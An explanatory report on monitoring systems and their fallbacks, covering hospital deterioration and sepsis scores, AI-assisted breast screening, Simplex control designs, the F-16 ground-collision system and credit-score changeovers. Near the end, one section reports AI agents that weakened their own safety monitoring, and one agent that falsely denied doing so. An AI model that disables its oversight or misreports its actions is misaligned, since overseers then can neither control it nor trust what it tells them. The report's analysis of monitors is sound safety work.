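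The main weakness of a before-and-after design is that the two periods may not be comparable. If the 180 days before the start fell mostly in winter, the 180 days after fell mostly in summer, when hospitals see different illnesses. Staggered starts help, because the seasons differ between departments, but three departments are too few to cancel out such effects. The study also ran through part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the number and type of patients were changing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* identifies another problem, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of unusually bad results to improve without help. A department that buys new software after its worst six months will probably do better in the next six even if the software has no effect.

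The study found that nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than it. Following the advice may have helped, but the researchers acknowledge that the better nurses may instead have known when the advice was right. The researchers also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study does not show whether the changes improved patients' health.

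Several of the researchers have financial links to the product. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. Levin and colleagues disclose that the university, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties, and that both men work for another Danaher subsidiary. Taylor reports research funding from a third Danaher subsidiary. Levin and Hinson also helped write the NEJM AI paper.

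Danaher funded the economic study, which estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million, or by $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as an average one. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the tool made room for a 9.6% rise in visits. If some of that rise would have happened anyway, both estimates of the tool's value to a hospital are too high.

### The Epic score at Stanford

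Stanford Hospital in California tested a live alarm without randomising patients. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, which had ranked patients slightly less accurately than NEWS in the Yale comparison. The index is a logistic regression on 31 measurements, but its supplier keeps the details secret. Stanford's software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted their nurse and doctor when it reached 65 out of 100. The nurse and doctor then had to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular treatment.

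Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare patients on either side of the alert threshold of 65. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is probably about as ill as one who peaks at 65.2, but only the second triggers the alert. The researchers drew one line through the outcomes of patients below 65 and another through those above it. A sudden drop between the lines at 65 estimates the alert's effect.

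The analysis used 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, out of 9,938 on four general wards in 2021 and 2022. At the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the hospital may have prevented anywhere from one such event for every 125 alerted patients to one for every 5.

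Several checks support the design. Patients who scored just above and just below the threshold of 65 were similar in age and in their other illnesses. Before the hospital switched on the alerts, there was no clear drop at 65. But the result depends somewhat on the range of scores included. Once the researchers added patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval included zero.

Deaths fell by 0.4 points, but the interval, from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more, is too wide to show whether the alert saved lives. The main outcome also consists largely of staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may feel less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient is no better. Transfers and calls may still have fallen because the alert helped prevent patients from getting worse, but this study can't distinguish that from a change in staff decisions.

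### How a weak score can still help

The Stanford result looks odd beside the Yale one. In a local validation at Stanford's threshold of 65, the index detected only about 20% of deteriorations, and only about 20% of its alarms were correct. But a patient benefits only if an alarm leads to a response that prevents harm, so a good response can make up for a mediocre score.

The table applies this to 100 patients who will deteriorate without help. The shares caught come from the high-risk thresholds in the Yale comparison, but the shares that staff prevent are invented.

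| Score | Caught | Prevented if the response works 5% of the time | Prevented if it works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 54 | 3 | 16 |
| NEWS | 67 | 3 | 20 |
| eCART | 76 | 4 | 23 |

With the weak response, replacing the Epic index with eCART prevents about one more deterioration, while keeping the Epic index and improving the response prevents about 13 more. A hospital whose staff ignore most alarms should therefore probably improve the response before buying a better score. Once the response is good, accuracy matters more, and switching from NEWS to eCART prevents about three more deteriorations.

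Stanford's study compared an alert followed by a meeting against no alert, so it gives no reason to prefer the Epic index to NEWS. A NEWS alert followed by the same meeting might have worked as well or better. Churpek and colleagues warn that a highly accurate model may not help patients unless it prompts staff to do something that saves lives. They also report studies in which the older eCART, which ranked patients no better than NEWS in the live data, was associated with fewer deaths.

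Randomised trials could settle more of this, but few exist. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial of early warning scores that randomised individual patients, and that trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* names the CONCERN trial as one of a handful that randomised groups of patients or introduced the system in stages. In a staged trial, wards switch to the new system in random order, so researchers can compare wards that have switched with those still waiting at the same time of year. This prevents seasonal changes from distorting the comparison.

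### Breast screening in Sweden

The best randomised evidence for handing part of a job to an opaque monitor comes from mammography. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to either standard screening or screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas.

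The trial therefore removed the second reader for most scans but kept a human reader for all of them, which reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

Screening leaves negatives unreviewed, because doctors do not biopsy women whose scans look normal. The researchers therefore waited and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Some of these cancers are new, and others were present but missed. The trial mainly tested whether the rate of interval cancers with the AI system was no more than 20% above the rate with standard screening.

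The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, were:

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI system narrowly passed. The trial did not show that the system reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%.

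Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 65 might have caused symptoms after the two-year follow-up ended, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up is needed to estimate how many cancers fall into each group.

The trial also can't show which part of the new system produced the results. Concentrating the second reader on risky scans may have helped, or the marks may have helped the radiologists notice tumours. A hospital that used the scores to save on second readers but switched off the marks would be using a system that the trial did not test. So would a hospital that let the software clear low-risk scans without any radiologist.

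### When US law exempts decision software

In the United States, how much a company must show regulators before selling a monitor to hospitals depends partly on whether clinicians can check its reasoning. Congress set the rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment
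- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software

The fourth condition is easier for transparent software to meet. Software that adds up a published scorecard and shows every item can probably meet it, and if the software also meets the other conditions, the company can sell it without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company with an opaque score may have to apply for clearance, as AgileMD did for eCART. Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, however transparent it is.

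In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on some software that gives a single recommendation. Urgent alarms are still hard to fit within the exemption because staff may have no time to review the basis for them.

The experiments on visible formulas and heatmaps give little support for the law's assumption that a clinician who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The exemption also lets a readable score reach patients with less testing than an opaque one, even though the readable score's points may be badly chosen.

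Clearance does not guarantee that an opaque product helps patients either. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. For nearly all the rest, a hospital that wants to know whether the device works on its patients will have to run its own test.

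## Experience with fallbacks and replacements in service

Even a well-tested monitor can fail in use, and the organisation then depends on its fallback. Aerospace engineers have worked out how a simple system can take over from a complex one in time. Hospitals and mortgage lenders have more experience of replacing one monitor with another, which has taken them years. Meanwhile, a fallback can deteriorate unnoticed, and an AI agent may even weaken the monitoring that is supposed to catch it.

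### Handing over before it is too late

Simplex is a control design that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It pairs a high-performance controller, which nobody has fully verified, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A switch decides whose commands reach the machine, so it is in effect a monitor with the power to act on its own alarms. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a basic version that works like this:

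1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The switch predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying out that command.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and the backup takes over.
5. The main controller gets control back once the danger has passed or, in some designs, once a person has checked the problem.

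The third step asks for more than a machine that is unharmed at the moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If a car can slow down at a rate a and the wall is a distance d away, braking works only while the speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2·a·d

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop before the wall is about 100 km/h at 50 metres away and about 32 km/h at 5 metres. The switch has to act before the car exceeds that speed, which may be long before a passenger sees anything wrong.

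The switch doesn't require information about how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the backup and the switch again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller. The two-channel theorem for reactors also relies on a simple system beside a complex one, but it assumes that either channel can act in time.

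### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

F-16 fighter jets have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. The pilot is the unverified main controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery, compares that path with a terrain map, and takes over if the two are about to meet. The recovery is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up.

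In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The handover worked when the pilot, the main controller, had failed completely, but one rescue isn't enough to establish a miss rate.

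The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because pilots might turn off a system that interfered, and one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", in which the jet pulls up when there is no danger, would probably make them do so. To find out when a rescue would feel unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The team decided that a rescue does not count as a nuisance if Auto GCAS takes over less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

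Few monitors could be held to as strict a limit on false alarms as Auto GCAS. It can wait until the last moment because physics determines when that moment comes, and because its single manoeuvre takes effect at once. A nurse who responds to an early warning score has no comparable way to determine the last moment to act, and no single action that takes effect at once.

The system does not start a recovery when a component it depends on has failed, because if its navigation sensors failed, for example, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system.

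### Unverified backups and shared information

Verifying a backup controller can be very hard when a machine moves in complicated ways. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking the backup's plans while the machine is running. The main controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state, such as parked at the side of the road. A switch simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the switch stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that passed.

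The proof of safety is that the machine starts with a safe plan and the switch only replaces one safe plan with another, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers make mistakes. In a simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision when they acted alone. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

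A switch that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, because a parked car is safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, that the main controller keeps control throughout if it always leaves a way out and the backup and the switch always find one when it exists. Both results depend on an accurate model of how the machine moves, so the design requires trust in the simulation instead of the backup.

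Another variant lets the monitor and the system it checks share information. In an earlier design for self-driving cars, a simple obstacle detector based on a laser scanner stops the car when the neural network misses an obstacle. The detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for parked cars that the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the detector use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries.

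Each design was tested ten times in a simulator with a neural network that failed to detect an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and never with either safety design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished the route in only one of ten runs with the older design, compared with seven with the new one. In a separate simulator, the safety layer also sent the planning software information about obstacles it had missed, and the car steered round them and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

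Safety engineers normally don't let a simple system rely on a complex one, because an error could then make both fail. Bansal and colleagues let the simple system use the complex system's outputs only if they neither affect nor are affected by the function being checked. Lane detection qualifies if it is separate from obstacle detection, but a shared step that cleans up the sensor data does not.

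Even permitted sharing can raise the risk of a system failure when several components fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes a system failure 20% of the time, an overlooked obstacle always causes one unless the safety layer catches it, and a lane error makes the new design's safety layer miss the obstacle half the time. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the chance of a system failure is 20% in the older design and 60% in the new one. The lane and obstacle estimates in the experiment also came from a single neural network, so it is doubtful that they would fail independently.

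The same rule is useful for ordinary monitors. If one program prepares the pulse readings for both a hospital's early warning score and its opaque replacement, an error in that program could prevent both from raising an alarm.

### Which monitors have a boundary to defend

All these designs need an unsafe region defined in advance and an action that reliably keeps the system out of it. Many monitoring tasks meet only one of these conditions.

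| Task | Can anyone write down the boundary? | Is there a reliable safe action? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a jet off the ground | Yes, from terrain maps and physics | Yes, level the wings and pull up |
| Stopping an AI agent from changing its own permissions | Yes, for a fixed list of actions | Usually, block the action |
| Filtering dangerous requests to a chatbot | No, because wording varies without limit | Yes, refuse |
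| Spotting patients who are deteriorating | Only in part, for extreme readings | No, because treatment can fail |
| Predicting which applicants will default | No | Yes, until the lender pays out the money |

A chatbot filter therefore has an easy fallback action but no clear rule for when to use it. The second row is the best match for Simplex outside engineering, though blocking an agent halfway through a job can itself do damage, for instance by leaving a database half converted.

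In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They acknowledge that correct behaviour is very hard to specify for open-ended neural networks. They therefore propose that such a model should not control the machine directly, but should produce explicit descriptions, such as a map of nearby objects, that ordinary software can check. Similarly, an organisation could require an AI agent to request each sensitive action through a form with fixed fields. A rule can check a payment amount in a field much more reliably than it can check a paragraph explaining why the payment is needed.

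### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals can't define exactly what counts as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression with fixed weights, simple enough to publish as a scorecard, but it was proprietary.

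Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model reached an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the alerts were justified, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case.

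Much of the gap came from timing. Epic had built the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. A score could therefore rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured the effect. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, little better than chance, for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most.

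Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses gradient boosting and learns from each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set each system's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model could score.

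| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients flagged who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version, which was more opaque, beat the first at every site and on every measure. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

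The model still misses many patients. Only the last row covers people who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs. If they were counted as misses, the model would catch about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases at this threshold instead of 60%. A hospital also can't copy another's settings, because Michigan would catch fewer cases at Emory's threshold of 37 than it does at 14.

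In the four systems, the new model raised the alerts while the old one kept scoring patients in the background, the reverse of the usual silent run. This allowed the two models to be compared, but the comparison may favour the new one, because its alerts could prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. The effect was probably small, since the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

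Epic's customers have been slow to switch. Researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the first version's problems in 2021, but the hospital used it for alerts until adopting the second version in November 2024. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. The delay has led to missed cases, but switching immediately without local testing would have repeated the original mistake. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in independent tests than in the company's own.

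### New credit scores for US mortgages

Unlike hospitals, which can switch one at a time, mortgage lenders have to switch more or less together, because most want to be able to sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies have long relied on a credit score called Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), is now bringing in two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. All three scores are proprietary, so the change provides little evidence about giving up transparency, but it is a rare example of a large replacement done in stages.

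Before the wider rollout, on 1 July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 scores covering roughly 2013 to 2025, as Nunes (2026) reported in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*. Lenders and investors could use the data to test their own models before relying on either score. Like other records of past loans, the data leave out applicants whom lenders refused.

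The old and new scores then ran side by side. In early September, the FHFA ended a limited rollout of VantageScore 4.0 by opening it to all lenders (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Later that month, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac unified their pricing for loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). By then, 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). An application can include a score that the lender doesn't rely on, so this figure may overstate how far lenders have moved to the new score.

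FICO 10T is further behind. More than 70 lenders had signed up for it by late July (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). In November, the FHFA set a target of September 2028 for the full rollout, more than two years after the data release (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). VantageScore's owner had already released version 5.0 by July 2026, so the version lenders are still adopting already has a successor.

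Running two scores at once can also weaken the check on borrowers. If a lender may choose whichever score looks better for an applicant, a risky borrower gets through unless both scores are bad. This is the "required agreement" arrangement, which raised the miss rate from 10% to 16.75% in the earlier example. Using the same pricing for both scores adds a calibration problem, because a loan to a borrower with a 700 should cost the same under either score only if 700 means about the same risk on both. Regulators can reduce the first problem by making each lender choose one score for all its loans over a set period.

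### When the fallback is a person

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt organisations' common assumption that staff can go back to doing a monitor's job themselves if it fails. The study covered four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others.

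| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors lost about a fifth of their ability to find them. After a similar loss, a human fallback that once caught 80 of every 100 bad cases would catch about 63.

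The fall in detection could have causes other than lost skill. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Detection with AI was also lower than before the AI was introduced, which suggests that workload or a change in patients explains part of the fall. The study also compared two periods without randomisation, so its evidence that skills decayed is only suggestive.

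If the decay is real, occasional practice may not prevent it. These doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, far more practice than a typical drill would provide, and their detection rate fell anyway. An organisation that relies on its staff as a fallback should therefore measure how many cases they catch unaided, as well as giving them practice. It should start measuring before the new monitor arrives, so that it has a baseline for later results.

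### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

A fallback can also fail because the system it monitors interferes with it. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

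A fallback must be out of reach of the agent it monitors. Keeping an old monitor alongside a new one adds no protection if the agent can change the settings of both. An F-16 pilot can switch off the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), but this is less of a risk because a conscious pilot also wants to avoid the ground and an unconscious one can't reach the switch.

### What a working fallback costs

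The cheapest fallback is an old monitor that nobody has got round to switching off, and it may not work when the organisation needs it. Keeping one in working order has several costs:

- Upkeep includes collecting the old monitor's inputs, repairing its software and checking that it is running. Hobbs and colleagues recommend regular "heartbeat" signals from each component, and checks that incoming data are within a reasonable range.
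- Recalibration means choosing a new threshold when the cases change, which takes a fresh set of cases with known outcomes. The four sepsis thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 for the same product.
- Drills take staff away from other work, and someone has to measure the results.
- Staff have to read the alarms of two monitors and know what to do when they disagree.
- A fallback with the power to raise alarms adds false ones, and people may respond by ignoring it or turning it off, as the F-16 pilot predicted.

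The earlier worked example can show when these costs are worth paying. There, the old monitor added at most £9,900 in false alarms per 10,000 cases. If the new monitor stopped raising alarms altogether, having the old one in place reduced the loss from £1,000,000 to £209,900. Suppose upkeep, recalibration and drills cost another £20,000 per 10,000 cases. If the old monitor catches nothing that the new one misses in normal operation, it pays for itself only if the new one is out of action for at least

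(9,900 + 20,000) / 800,000 = 3.7%

of the time, or about two weeks a year. An organisation that would notice and repair a breakdown within a day therefore can't justify this fallback by breakdowns alone. But at £10,000 a miss, the old monitor would also cover its costs by catching three bad cases in every 10,000 that the new one overlooks. The organisation can count those cases while both monitors are running, as long as it records which monitor raised each alarm.
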